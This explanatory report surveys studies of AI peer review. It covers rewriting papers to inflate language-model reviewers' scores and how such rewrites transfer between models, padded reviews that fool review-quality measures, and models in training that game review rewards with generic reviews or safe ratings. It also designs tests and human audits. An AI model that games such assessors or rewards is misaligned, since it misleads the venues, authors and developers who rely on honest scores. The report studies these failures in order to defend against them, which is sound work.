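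Li and colleagues also report that for more than 60% of papers, at least one of the three rewrites got a higher mean score than the original, counting increases that were not statistically significant. This is not evidence that rewriting raises scores. If the original and its three rewrites were equally good, each would be equally likely to get the highest mean, so at least one rewrite would beat the original 75% of the time, or somewhat less allowing for ties.

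At the noise levels Yang and colleagues measured, a paper would almost never gain a full point by luck. If their reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, about 11% of papers would gain a full point in at least one of eight rounds. Hatzel and colleagues measured the effect of chance directly by also rescoring the unedited papers ten times. At the end, 27% of these had a higher score than at the start and 28% had a lower one.

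| Criterion | Reported success rate | Rate if rewriting did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, significant rise, best of 3 | About 38% | 12–14% |
| Li and colleagues, any rise, best of 3 | Over 60% | Up to 75% |
| Yang and colleagues, rise of at least 1 point | 75.1% | Near 0%, or 11% with noisier reviewers |
| Hatzel and colleagues, any rise, cosmetic edits | 36% | 27% (measured) |

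In Hatzel and colleagues' study, cosmetic editing raised the share of papers with a better score by nine percentage points. The effect is real but small, about 0.2 standard deviations. It was larger for papers that the conference had rejected, where scores rose for 42% and fell for 19%.

Hatzel and colleagues adapted their default rule from Baumann and colleagues' prompt, removing instructions that could lead to deeper changes. The rule had no significant effect at their strict threshold of 0.1%, possibly because part of the original gain came from the added content. The models also differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

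The adversarial rule, which allowed the editor to invent results, helped less than the cosmetic rule did. Under the adversarial rule, 36% of scores rose and 28% fell, though Hatzel and colleagues had expected a large increase. The editor mostly elaborated on the methods and rarely made up evidence, which they attribute to the model's safety training. The additions may also have introduced contradictions that the reviewer penalised. Because the editor fabricated so little, the result doesn't show whether fabrication raises scores.

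Averaging only over successes also inflates the gain. With eight reviews of each version and a standard deviation of 0.6, a rise has to be about half a point to count as significant, and rises that reach that threshold by chance alone average 0.62. Li and colleagues report larger gains, 1.31 and 0.88, but neither is an estimate of a typical author's gain.

Using only new abstracts, Li and colleagues succeeded with four of the 20 *Nature Communications* papers (20%) for Gemini 3 Flash and one (5%) for GPT 5.4 Mini. Chance predicts one success in 20, but four would happen by luck less than 2% of the time, so Gemini probably did respond to the new abstracts. The researchers suggest that the abstract has less influence in these papers because they are about twice as long.

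A larger search can raise scores more through luck, as well as through any real improvement. Li and colleagues took one paper on which the attack had failed and raised the budget about 17-fold, trying 200 rewrites with eight reviews each. They report a gain of around one point beyond an earlier gain of half a point. If the reported scores are those used in the search, luck alone could add about 0.58 points.

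### Which edits raise the score

Li and colleagues raised the ratings of some papers by changing only the abstract. In those papers, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more on average than the score for presentation. The averages again cover only successes, which inflates all three scores, but that doesn't obviously explain why presentation rose least.

The ratings of the rewritten papers also varied less between reviews, except where the rewriter had strengthened the claims. An area chair who sees several similar scores may trust them more, so a rewrite can both inflate a score and make it look reliable.

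Yang and colleagues had a language model compare the reviews before and after each round and judge whether the praise had become stronger and the criticism harsher. Praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds. Criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. Edits that stressed strengths therefore worked more reliably than edits that tried to answer objections, as the latter often seemed to draw the reviewer's attention to the problem.

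In 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose, the criticism also became harsher. Jiang and colleagues found a similar conflict between text and score in reviews of fabricated papers.

The acceptance rate also varied with the type of edit. The system accepted 30.8% of all rounds as improvements. It accepted 49.3% of rounds that repositioned the paper against earlier work, 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion of existing results, and 27.8% of those that polished sentences. These are associations and don't show how well each type of edit would have worked alone, because the system chose its edits in response to the reviews and usually combined several.

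The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers. Yang and colleagues say the judge was always a different model from the reviewer and attacker, but their list of settings contradicts this for the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. They validated the judge on pairs of human ICLR reviews with very different ratings, and it usually identified the more critical review.

One of their cases shows a changed interpretation. A paper proposed a new measure for the quality of data embeddings and tested it on two datasets with five methods. Sonnet 4.5 rated it 3 and criticised the use of "only two datasets". The system then rewrote the paper to present the datasets as complementary, and Sonnet 4.5 repeated that description as a strength and softened its criticism. The rating rose to 6, and the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3 out of 4.

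Of the six original weaknesses, three disappeared from the review and three became milder, while two new ones matched limitations that the rewriter had deliberately mentioned. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reviewer mistook the appearance of dealing with a problem for a solution. That explanation fits the complaint about datasets well, but it fits the complaint about a missing analysis of computational complexity less well, because the rewriter added one. Unless that analysis was empty, it answered the complaint.

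When a paper's weaknesses were concrete gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, the scores achieved through framing usually levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 however long the search continued, so the assessors were still responding to the evidence to some extent.

Li and colleagues found the largest effects among papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. Scores rose significantly for more than half of these papers, by at least 1.25 points on average, and for fewer than 30% of borderline papers, by around 0.75 points. The rating scale may explain part of the difference in size. The ICLR form they used describes only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a step up from "reject" adds two points, while a step across the acceptance threshold adds only one. The higher success rate among clearly rejected papers is still a problem for using AI reviewers in triage.

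### Rewrites made for a different reviewer

Authors usually don't know which model or prompt a venue uses, but they can optimise a paper against a model they have access to and hope the effect carries over. All three studies that tried this found some transfer. In Baumann and colleagues' study, rewrites by GPT models also raised Claude's scores, although GPT reviewers' scores tended to rise more.

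Li and colleagues tested their abstracts on larger models of the same family, on models from the other company, and with prompts that gave more or less guidance. The success rate generally fell, while the gain among successful papers stayed about the same. They treat the stable gain as a sign that the abstracts transfer well, but it is weak evidence because a rise must be fairly large to count as a success. The drop in success rate is more informative. However, they did not optimise for transfer, and a determined author could test each rewrite against several models.

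Yang and colleagues had each reviewer score papers that the system had optimised against another one:

| Optimised against | Scored by Sonnet 4 | Scored by Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 with the matching reviewer and 0.88 with a different one. The 0.88 gain comes from new reviews that played no part in choosing the winning version, so selection noise can't have produced it.

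The differences between reviewers are large. Papers optimised against Sonnet 4.5 gained more in Sonnet 4's scores than in Sonnet 4.5's, so Sonnet 4's scores seem to be easier to raise. Papers optimised against GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing in Sonnet 4.5's scores. The sample may be only five papers, because all nine values are multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be if five papers each had three whole-number reviews. These papers also seem to be atypical, since Sonnet 4's gain on them is 2.27, well above its 1.47 on the full set.

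Papers optimised under ICLR's guidelines also scored higher when Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them under the NeurIPS (+0.60) and ICML (+0.53) guidelines, which both use six-point scales. Keeping the prompt secret would therefore give a venue only limited protection. Hatzel and colleagues did not test transfer to other models or prompts, so their 36% applies to an author who has the reviewer's exact model and prompt.

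The organisers of NeurIPS 2024 met this weakness when they tested a language-model assistant for the author checklist, a form on which authors state how their paper meets the conference's standards. Baumann and colleagues cite an evaluation of that trial, by Alexander Goldberg and colleagues, as having found the assistant helpful but gameable. This doesn't by itself show that participating authors cheated. A checklist is also easier to game than a whole paper, because authors write the answers that the assistant checks. They may be able to pass the check by improving an answer without changing the paper.

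### When clearer writing deserves a higher score

All of these experiments face a serious objection. If a new abstract explains a contribution that the old one obscured, the higher score corrects a mistake. On this view, the studies show that AI reviewers reward good writing, as human reviewers do.

Baumann and colleagues reply that their rewrites were fully automatic, with no author checking them and no new experiments, and that the changes served the reviewer's preferences. They add that authors are responsible for anything false that the model inserts, and that papers would come to resemble one another. These are good reasons to discourage the practice, but they don't answer the objection, because an automatic rewrite can still be clearer and may deserve its higher score.

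Li and colleagues argue that the text did not become more fluent, based on how predictable it was to GPT-2 XL, an old language model. The new abstracts were slightly less predictable than the originals when the rewriter had worked from a summary, and about as predictable under the other two strategies. Predictability is a poor measure of clarity, because a specific sentence with an unusual number in it is less predictable than a vague one and often easier to understand. The formula they print for fluency also gives higher values to less predictable text, the reverse of what they intend, so even the direction of the small change is uncertain.

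Their soundness result is a better reply, but it isn't conclusive either. ICLR's soundness score covers whether the evidence supports the central claims, so a paper could deserve a higher score if its abstract made more careful claims about the same experiments. Li and colleagues told the model that wrote new abstracts to preserve scientific caution, so some of its versions may have improved in this way. A higher soundness score would be harder to justify after a paraphrase that left every claim unchanged.

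Yang and colleagues have the most convincing answer. They accept that clarity can earn credit, but point out that a paper with two datasets still has two datasets after the authors call them complementary. The reviewer changed its assessment of the evidence although the paper contained no new evidence. They also found that sentence polishing had very little effect, which counts against better prose as the explanation for the gains. However, the dataset example is a single chosen case, and the polishing result comes from comparing types of edit that the system did not assign at random.

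They also concede that the line between clarification and manipulation is unclear. A rewritten account of earlier work may place a paper fairly or exaggerate its novelty, and only someone who knows that work can tell which. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of research on AI-written papers and AI reviews. They hold that if a score changes while the science stays fixed, the evaluator is sensitive to presentation. The change doesn't by itself show whether the cause was clearer writing or manipulation, or that a venue's decisions would change.

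Experts still need to score both the original and rewritten versions. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study and say they cannot tell whether their edits would sway human reviewers. The original reviewers have already seen the papers, so a tester would need new experts. Each should see only one version of a paper and not know that another exists. They should rate soundness and contribution separately from presentation, and check whether the framing matches the evidence.

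The test compares how much the rewrite raises an assessor's scores with how much it raises the experts' scores. If the assessor's scores go up by 1.2 points and the experts' by 0.3, the excess is 0.9. Framing can mislead people too, so a rise in the experts' scores would not prove that the rewrite was honest, and the experts also need to check the claims. Some papers should have an extra version with a planted error, to show that these experts notice real differences in quality.

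Such a study is expensive but feasible. If expert scores for the same paper vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the tester needs about 140 papers, with one expert for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point rise at the 5% significance level. That makes 280 reviews. About 35 papers are enough to detect a full-point rise. If rewriting raised an automated assessor's scores by 1.2 points, the tester could compare that rise with the change in human experts' scores for roughly the cost of reviewing a small workshop.

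## Scoring the reviewers' reports

A review can mislead through presentation just as a paper can, so a review scorer has to tell a careful report from one that only looks careful. Conferences have reason to want such a tool. At the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly for vague criticisms, according to Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

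Editors can use scores for reviewers' reports to give reviewers private feedback or to find careless reports, and developers can use the scores as the reward for training a model to write reviews. As with scores for papers, the pressure to game them grows as more depends on them.

### A plain review and a padded one

The invented chest X-ray paper from the first section can show what the common measures respond to. Its authors divided their data by image instead of by patient, which makes the main claim false. The four reviewers missed this and gave the paper an average of 6.5. Suppose a fifth reviewer finds the error, rates the paper 3 and writes:

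> Appendix B shows that the authors split the data by image. X-rays of the same patient are therefore in both the training and test sets, so the 94% accuracy is too high. Please split the data by patient and report the new accuracy.

A padded version keeps this text and adds five sentences:

> This paper addresses a timely and important problem in medical imaging. The experiments in Section 4 should include more recent methods. Table 2 should report results on more datasets. Figure 3 needs a clearer caption. The authors should discuss the limitations in more depth.

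A reviewer could write these additions without reading the paper, since nearly every machine-learning paper has a Section 4, a Table 2 and a Figure 3. Suppose another reviewer had complained about missing recent methods and too few datasets.

| Measure | Plain | Padded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 44 | 89 |
| Other reviewer's complaints covered | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Comments that request a change | 1 | 5 |
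| Comments that refer to a place in the paper | 1 | 4 |
| Distance from the average rating of 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Errors found that undermine the main claim | 1 | 1 |

The padded review scores better on overlap and on both comment counts, although the paper's authors now have to find the one comment that matters among five. The distance from the average rating doesn't depend on the review's text at all. The fifth reviewer could reduce it from 3.5 to 0.5 by ignoring the error and giving the paper a 6.

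Real measures of overlap have the same weakness. The oldest, BLEU and ROUGE, count words and phrases that a review shares with a human one. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a review can score well on them by using the human reviewer's vocabulary to argue the opposite. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024), an instructor graded about 180 student reviews of class projects, and reviews with higher ROUGE scores tended to get lower grades (correlation −0.24).

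Matching complaints by meaning makes more sense. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to split reviews into separate concerns, then measured how many of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers each review covered. On ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52%, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of what the others had raised. But GPT-5 made a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers. When they counted only as many weaknesses per review as an average human reviewer raises, GPT-5 and the human reviewers covered about the same share. Even the adjusted measure gives no credit for a correct criticism that nobody else made.

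Models also score higher than human reviewers on counts of actionable comments. The three models that Fichtl and colleagues tested attached a recommendation to at least 97% of the weaknesses they listed, compared with 69% for people. The models more often recommended further experiments, while people more often asked for clarification. An extra experiment can take authors weeks, so a measure that counts every request as a benefit may reward reviews that waste their time.

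### A language model as judge

Another approach is to give a language model the paper and the review and have it rate the review against a rubric. This can work better than counting. In Xu and colleagues' class data, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the instructor's grades, the highest of any measure they tried.

Fichtl and colleagues found that an LLM judge can also give high marks to reviews that show little judgement. They collected the versions of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers had seen, generated reviews with three models, and had GPT-5 rate all the reviews from 1 to 7.

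| Reviewer | Judged quality | Mean length in words | Mean rating of accepted papers | Mean rating of rejected papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 3,447 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 2,579 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 | 3.5 | 1,893 | 8.00 | 8.03 |
| Human | 3.5 | 454 | 5.18 | 3.65 |

The clearest case is Qwen3, whose reviews the judge rated far above the human ones even though Qwen3 gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same rating. It covered 26% of the human concerns classed as essential, while GPT-5 covered 46%. Its reviews were also slightly more general than human reviews according to GranuScore, a measure of how abstract a text is. The judge still gave them 4.4 out of 5 for evidence, compared with 2.5 for the human reviews.

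Llama 4's reviews were fluent, but the judge rated them no higher than the human ones and gave them a low mark for evidence. They rarely pointed to specific places in a paper, and 47 of the 50 contained phrases such as "highly recommend". On a second set of 31 papers from *Nature Communications*, the gap between Qwen3 (5.9) and human reviewers (4.6) was smaller.

GPT-5 was both a reviewer and the judge, and Fichtl and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own reviews. It gave them full marks on four of the five detailed criteria for every ICLR paper, so those scores can't distinguish its better reviews from its worse ones. This bias doesn't obviously explain Qwen3's high scores, though a style common to machine-written reviews might. No human experts rated the reviews, so some of the models' lead over human reviewers could also be deserved.

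Using several judges helps less than it may seem. In *EGTR-Review* (2026), three judge models agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement), but judges that all prefer long, polished text would agree just as closely. *EGTR-Review* warns that model preference and prompt wording may still affect the scores, so it adds a human evaluation.

### Measuring information

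Xu and colleagues designed GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, to resist padding and polish. It estimates how much one review reveals about another reviewer's review of the same paper. A language model first rewrites both reviews as summaries in a standard style, so that tone and wording matter less. A second model then estimates how probable the other reviewer's summary is, once with the review in view and once without it:

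GEM = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Here x is the summary of the review being scored and y is the summary of the other review. Suppose the other reviewer asks for more datasets, a request so common that the model gives it a probability of 0.5 without x. If x contains the same request and raises the probability to 0.8, the gain is 0.7 bits. If x raises the probability of an unusual complaint from 0.01 to 0.5, the gain is 5.6 bits. Generic criticisms should therefore score low even when both reviews make them. A variant, GEM-S, gives the model the paper's abstract when estimating both probabilities, so a review gets no credit for repeating the abstract.

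To test these measures, Xu and colleagues altered human reviews of 300 ICLR 2023 papers. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score moved.

| Change to the review | Score should | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete every other sentence | fall | −0.07 | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | fall | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
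| Replace the review with one written from the abstract alone | fall | +0.02 | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase the review | not rise | +0.03 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | not rise | −0.20 | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o reacted most strongly to missing sentences, and padding raised its scores only slightly. Its serious failure, shown in the third row, was scoring reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had the whole paper. GEM and GEM-S passed all five tests, but their correlations with the instructor's grades (0.43 and 0.48) were slightly lower than GPT-4o's.

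Several large models scored above the human average on GEM and GEM-S. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models repeat strengths and limitations stated in the paper, which human reviewers tend to leave out. When the scorer also received a summary of those statements, human reviewers scored highest. A reviewer could therefore raise a GEM score by copying the paper's limitations section, unless the scorer accounts for that section.

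The method also needs other reviews written by people. Xu and colleagues warn that if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's text, GPT-4o might get the highest score. This is a practical concern because Pangram's detector classed many ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. GEM also rewards a review for helping to predict another review, so two reviewers who make the same mistake raise each other's scores, while the fifth reviewer's discovery in the X-ray paper would add little to that reviewer's score.

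### The ICLR 2025 feedback trial

In an experiment at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues gave reviewers automated feedback and observed what the reviewers did with it. The team later published the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The Review Feedback Agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, checked reviews for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model drafted feedback separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty points, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automated tests then blocked feedback that, for example, restated the review. The agent posted its comments about an hour after a review came in and cost around 50 cents per review.

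Before reviewing began, Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would be eligible for feedback. This made 22,467 reviews eligible and left 22,364 as controls. The agent judged 2,692 of the eligible reviews good enough already, and its feedback on another 829 failed the automated tests, so the remaining 18,946 received feedback.

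Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so feedback did not cause all of the revisions. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the first leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but got none. Even if none of those were revised, 22.4% of all selected reviews were, so being selected raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

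Machine-learning researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and found the revised ones clearer and more informative. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average, and people tend to favour longer reviews, so length may account for part of the preference. The comparison also covers only reviewers who chose to revise. Across all selected reviews, feedback added an average of 14 words compared with the control group.

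The feedback played no direct part in acceptance decisions, and only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see it. It may have influenced decisions indirectly, because reviewers in the feedback group had longer discussions with authors and changed their scores more often afterwards. Thakkar and colleagues do not list a change in acceptance rates among their main findings.

Reviewers had little reason to game the agent, which gave no score, commented only once and let them decide what to change. The trial is good evidence that feedback can prompt reviewers to revise, but much weaker evidence of how the agent would perform if a conference used it to rank or penalise reviewers.

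### Rewards for models that write reviews

A model in training gains from a high score every time, so the details of the reward matter. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, combined two parts:

R = γ × R_rule + (1 − γ) × R_judge

R_rule = α × exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²) − β × m, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The first part rewards the model for predicting a rating ŝ close to the average human rating s, and subtracts a penalty for each of m missing components, such as a required section. R_judge is 1 if a judge model ranks the review above a reference review and 0 otherwise. α, β and γ set the relative weight of the terms, and σ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the rating error grows.

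Zeng and colleagues added the judge because a model rewarded only for its rating learned to earn the reward with generic reviews that had little analysis. They also found that, without earlier training on example reviews, the model's ratings collapsed to around 6. To discourage safe guesses, they used fewer papers with average ratings between 5 and 6 and more with extreme ratings.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained an agent that moves through the paper and keeps a log of claims, questions and findings. Each step receives a weighted sum of four terms:

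r = w₁ × validity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × quality + w₄ × (1 − |ŝ − s| / 9)

The agent's validity score drops by a point for an invalid action, such as citing a log entry that doesn't exist or finishing before it has read all the main sections. This makes it harder to earn the reward by reviewing a paper without reading it. The completeness score gives credit for including a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score. The quality score is the average of two ratings by a judge model, one for technical depth and one for grounding in the paper.

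The last term rewards agreement with human ratings, but giving every paper the same rating would score well on it. In Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, always answering 4.3 would be wrong by about one point on average and score about 0.89. GPT-5's ratings of the same papers correlated with the human average at 0.62, so they contained real information, but they were 2.5 points too high on average and could score at most 0.72.

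Su and colleagues wanted to avoid judge models, which they consider inconsistent. Their reward for InternReviewer adds up four terms:

R = similarity + format + tool use + citations

The similarity score comes from a model that compares the review with a human one. The format score rewards including the required sections, adds 0.5 points if the text has between 2,000 and 10,000 characters, and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't. The upper limit discourages endless padding, but the lower one encourages some. The fifth reviewer's plain report has fewer than 300 characters and would gain a full point with enough filler to reach 2,000. The tool-use term rewards a moderate number of literature searches and penalises making none or too many. The citation term penalises invented references and "citation stuffing", meaning too many citations for the number of sources.

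After training, InternReviewer scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the similarity measure used in its reward (−0.91 against −2.05, where higher is better). On a second similarity measure, which was not used in training, GPT-5.2 scored higher (0.95 against 0.90). InternReviewer started from a model that scored 0.79 on the second measure, so training did improve it, but the first measure alone would exaggerate the gain. Developers can detect this kind of exaggeration by keeping at least one measure out of the reward.

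Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, reward nine aspects of a review, including criticism, praise and suggestions, with up to one point each. They add a small reward for format and two for agreement with background material that other models prepared, namely descriptions of the figures and an assessment of the paper's novelty:

agreement = consistent sentences / relevant sentences

A review that never mentions the material gets zero, but a single consistent sentence gets the full point. The classifiers that sort the sentences are fairly unreliable, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.66. During training, criticism tended to fall as agreement with the novelty assessment rose. The model was apparently learning to contradict the assessment less, which is an improvement only where the assessment was right.

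| System | Closest thing to a check that a criticism is true | What can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReviewRL | The judge considers factual accuracy among other qualities | False claims that the judge believes |
| ProReviewer | The judge rates grounding, and cited log entries must exist | False log entries |
| InternReviewer | References must appear in the agent's search results | False claims about the paper or about a real reference |
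| REM-CTX | Sentences must agree with prepared background material | Errors in the material, and claims it doesn't cover |

None of these rewards directly checks whether a review's claims about the paper are true. In a human audit of ProReviewer, log entries supported 98.3% of the points in its reviews, but only 87.2% of the cited entries were faithful to the paper. ProReviewer had the highest average quality score of all the systems in its study, but it found only 27% of the logical errors planted in a separate set of papers, and the next best system found 21%.

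Authors' replies could provide a better signal, because authors know whether a criticism applies. Wu and colleagues describe GoodPoint, a system that uses replies to identify valid and actionable comments. But authors have an interest in rejecting damaging criticisms, and they may concede minor ones to please the reviewer.

### Tests for a review scorer

A tester can check a scorer with altered reviews, much as planted errors and rewrites check an assessor of papers. To test for padding, the tester adds text that gives the authors nothing new and confirms that the score doesn't rise. Generic requests like those in the padded X-ray review make a harder test than meaningless filler, because they resemble real criticism and often match what other reviewers wrote. The tester should also delete some substantive comments and confirm that the score falls, since a scorer that gives every review the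 same mark would pass the padding test.

Testing how confident false criticisms are scored requires a different design, because rewriting a true criticism to make it false may also change its style. Papers with planted errors avoid this problem. A review that correctly names a planted error is true of the altered paper and false of the original, so the tester can attach the same text to both. In the X-ray example, the tester would attach the plain review to the original paper and to a copy whose appendix says that the authors divided the data by patient. The review should score much lower with the copy. Scoring another version of the review, with "probably" replaced by "clearly" throughout, would show whether confidence alone raises the score.

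As with papers, the test should also include some real mistakes. Wu and colleagues list a suitable collection, ReviewCritique, which labels individual review sentences with 23 types of error.

The last test attaches reviews to the wrong papers. The mismatch is easy to catch when a review of a chemistry paper is attached to a paper on language models, so the tester should mostly swap reviews between papers on the same topic. A scorer that ignores the paper will give a review the same score with either one. If the score drops only slightly, such as from 5.8 with the review's own paper to 5.6 with another, nearly all of it comes from text that would fit either paper. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier tool, the mismatch score in a system called SEA, that predicts how inconsistent a review is with a paper.

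Most of the measures in this section can't pass the test with false criticisms because they don't use the paper's text. Overlap with other reviews, comment counts, distance from the human rating and GEM all stay the same when the appendix changes. GEM-S uses only the abstract, so it stays the same too. A judge model that reads the whole paper could pass, but GPT-4o prefers reviews written from the abstract, which is a reason to run the test before relying on a judge model.

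## Auditing the assessor with human experts

In a human audit, experts on the subject read a chosen sample of what the assessor wrote and judge whether its criticisms are true and whether they matter by the standards of the field. Tests with planted errors and rewritten papers can't show this for ordinary papers, because they only measure how the assessor reacts to changes the tester made. Each case can take an expert hours, so the tester has to choose the experts, cases and questions carefully.

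### Choosing the people and the cases

Auditors should work in the paper's own subfield. In the study with 45 scientists mentioned in the first section, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) used a paper only if one of the scientists matched its subfield. A limited grasp of a subfield's methods was one of the main causes of wrong AI criticisms in that study, and an auditor from a neighbouring field might well make the same mistake. The paper's authors know it best, but they have a stake in the answer. The people who built the assessor also have a stake, so they shouldn't audit it or choose the auditors.

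When one auditor judges a criticism incorrect, that verdict should go to a second auditor before anyone counts it, because experts disagree about what counts as a valid criticism. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, and the two agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who applied the labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less affected by this imbalance, and it puts the agreement at 0.82 out of 1. But the label that matters in an audit is the rare one, "incorrect". If both raters were equally strict, the published figures imply that the second scientist confirmed only about a third of the criticisms that the first had called incorrect.

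The audit needs a random sample of cases, because only a random sample can estimate how often the assessor is wrong overall. The tester should also include cases where the score was close to the cut-off, because a small mistake there can change the outcome, and cases where the assessor and the human reviewers disagreed, which are a good place to look for errors. Disagreements can't replace the random sample, though, because the assessor and the reviewers can make the same mistake. All four human reviewers liked the invented X-ray paper despite its flaw, so if the assessor missed the flaw too, there would be no disagreement to check.

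The extra cases are harder than average, so the tester has to weight the results. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 papers, auditors check 40 from each of three groups:

| Group | Papers | Audited | Serious errors by the assessor | Estimated errors in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score close to the cut-off | 120 | 40 | 6 | 18 |
| Assessor and reviewers disagree | 80 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
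| All others | 800 | 40 | 1 | 20 |

The auditors found 17 errors in 120 cases, or 14%. The weighted estimate is 58 errors in 1,000 papers, or 5.8%. This estimate is rough because a third of those 58 errors come from a single error in the largest group. Auditing more of the ordinary papers would make it more reliable.

A clean audit also rules out less than it seems to. Suppose auditors check 60 randomly chosen cases and find no serious error, having agreed beforehand on what counts as one. If the assessor makes serious errors at a rate p, the chance of 60 clean cases is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At p = 4.9% that chance is still 5%, so with the usual 95% confidence the audit rules out only rates above about 5%. For a conference that decides on 13,763 papers, as ICLR did in 2026, a 5% rate would mean almost 700 serious errors. When auditors find no serious errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number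 of cases, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean cases. If they find one serious error in 60 cases, the limit rises to about 8%.

In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists spent 469 hours on 109 assessments of papers, or 4.3 hours each. At that pace, 60 cases would take 258 hours and 300 cases nearly 1,300. Auditing a single AI review would be quicker, because the scientists rated about 36 criticisms per paper, but the auditor would still have to read the paper.

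### Hiding who wrote the review

An auditor who thinks a model wrote a review may score it higher or lower for that reason. Removing the reviewer's name doesn't prevent this, since AI reviews often have a recognisable layout and are usually much longer. The tester can put all reviews into the same layout, compare reviews of similar length and randomise the order. For a stronger control, the tester can have a language model rewrite the human reviews in the AI's style, or rewrite both human and AI reviews in a neutral style. Someone then has to check that the rewriting hasn't added, sharpened or lost a criticism.

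At the end of the audit, the auditors can be asked to guess which reviews a model wrote. If the AI reviews did well only with auditors who guessed right, the result may reflect opinions about AI more than the quality of the reviews.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers presented each criticism as a claim followed by quotations with comments, while the human reviewers wrote ordinary prose. The scientists could probably tell them apart, and it's hard to say which way that would have pushed their ratings.

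### Asking for a preference or checking each claim

The quickest question to ask an expert is which of two reviews is better. The expert can then consider things a checklist leaves out, such as whether a review concentrates on the right problem. But the answer combines judgments of truth, importance, tone and length, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

In a claim check, experts judge each criticism in a review separately. Kim and colleagues had them first decide whether the criticism was correct, meaning that the problem exists and the reviewer states it clearly. If it was correct, they rated it as significant, marginal or not worth including. If it was at least marginal, they decided whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. The comment about dividing X-rays by patient and the comment about a figure caption could both be correct, but they would get different ratings for significance.

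Checking the assessor's claims shows whether they are right, but not what the assessor left out. To measure omissions, auditors can read the paper and list its serious problems before they see any review. This takes longer, but it keeps a confident review from influencing what they notice. They can give an overall preference after they finish checking.

### Paid experts against Claude Opus 4.8

The strongest evidence for AI reviews so far comes from King and Worthington, who posted their comparison with human reviews in October 2026. The human reviews come from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. This makes the comparison much tougher than one with reviews by overworked volunteers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The sample covers every eligible submission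 from 2019 to 2026, with 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts, ten of which were reviewed twice.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions: with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and with a prompt written for it and web search. King and Worthington then had GPT-5.5 compare the AI and human reviews, choosing a judge from a different company so that no model would grade its own family. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judge saw every pair in both orders. A review won only if the judge preferred it both times, so a judge that always favoured the first review would have awarded no wins.

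*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI review won overall in all 134 pairs. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly selected pairs without knowing that a model had written one review in each. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

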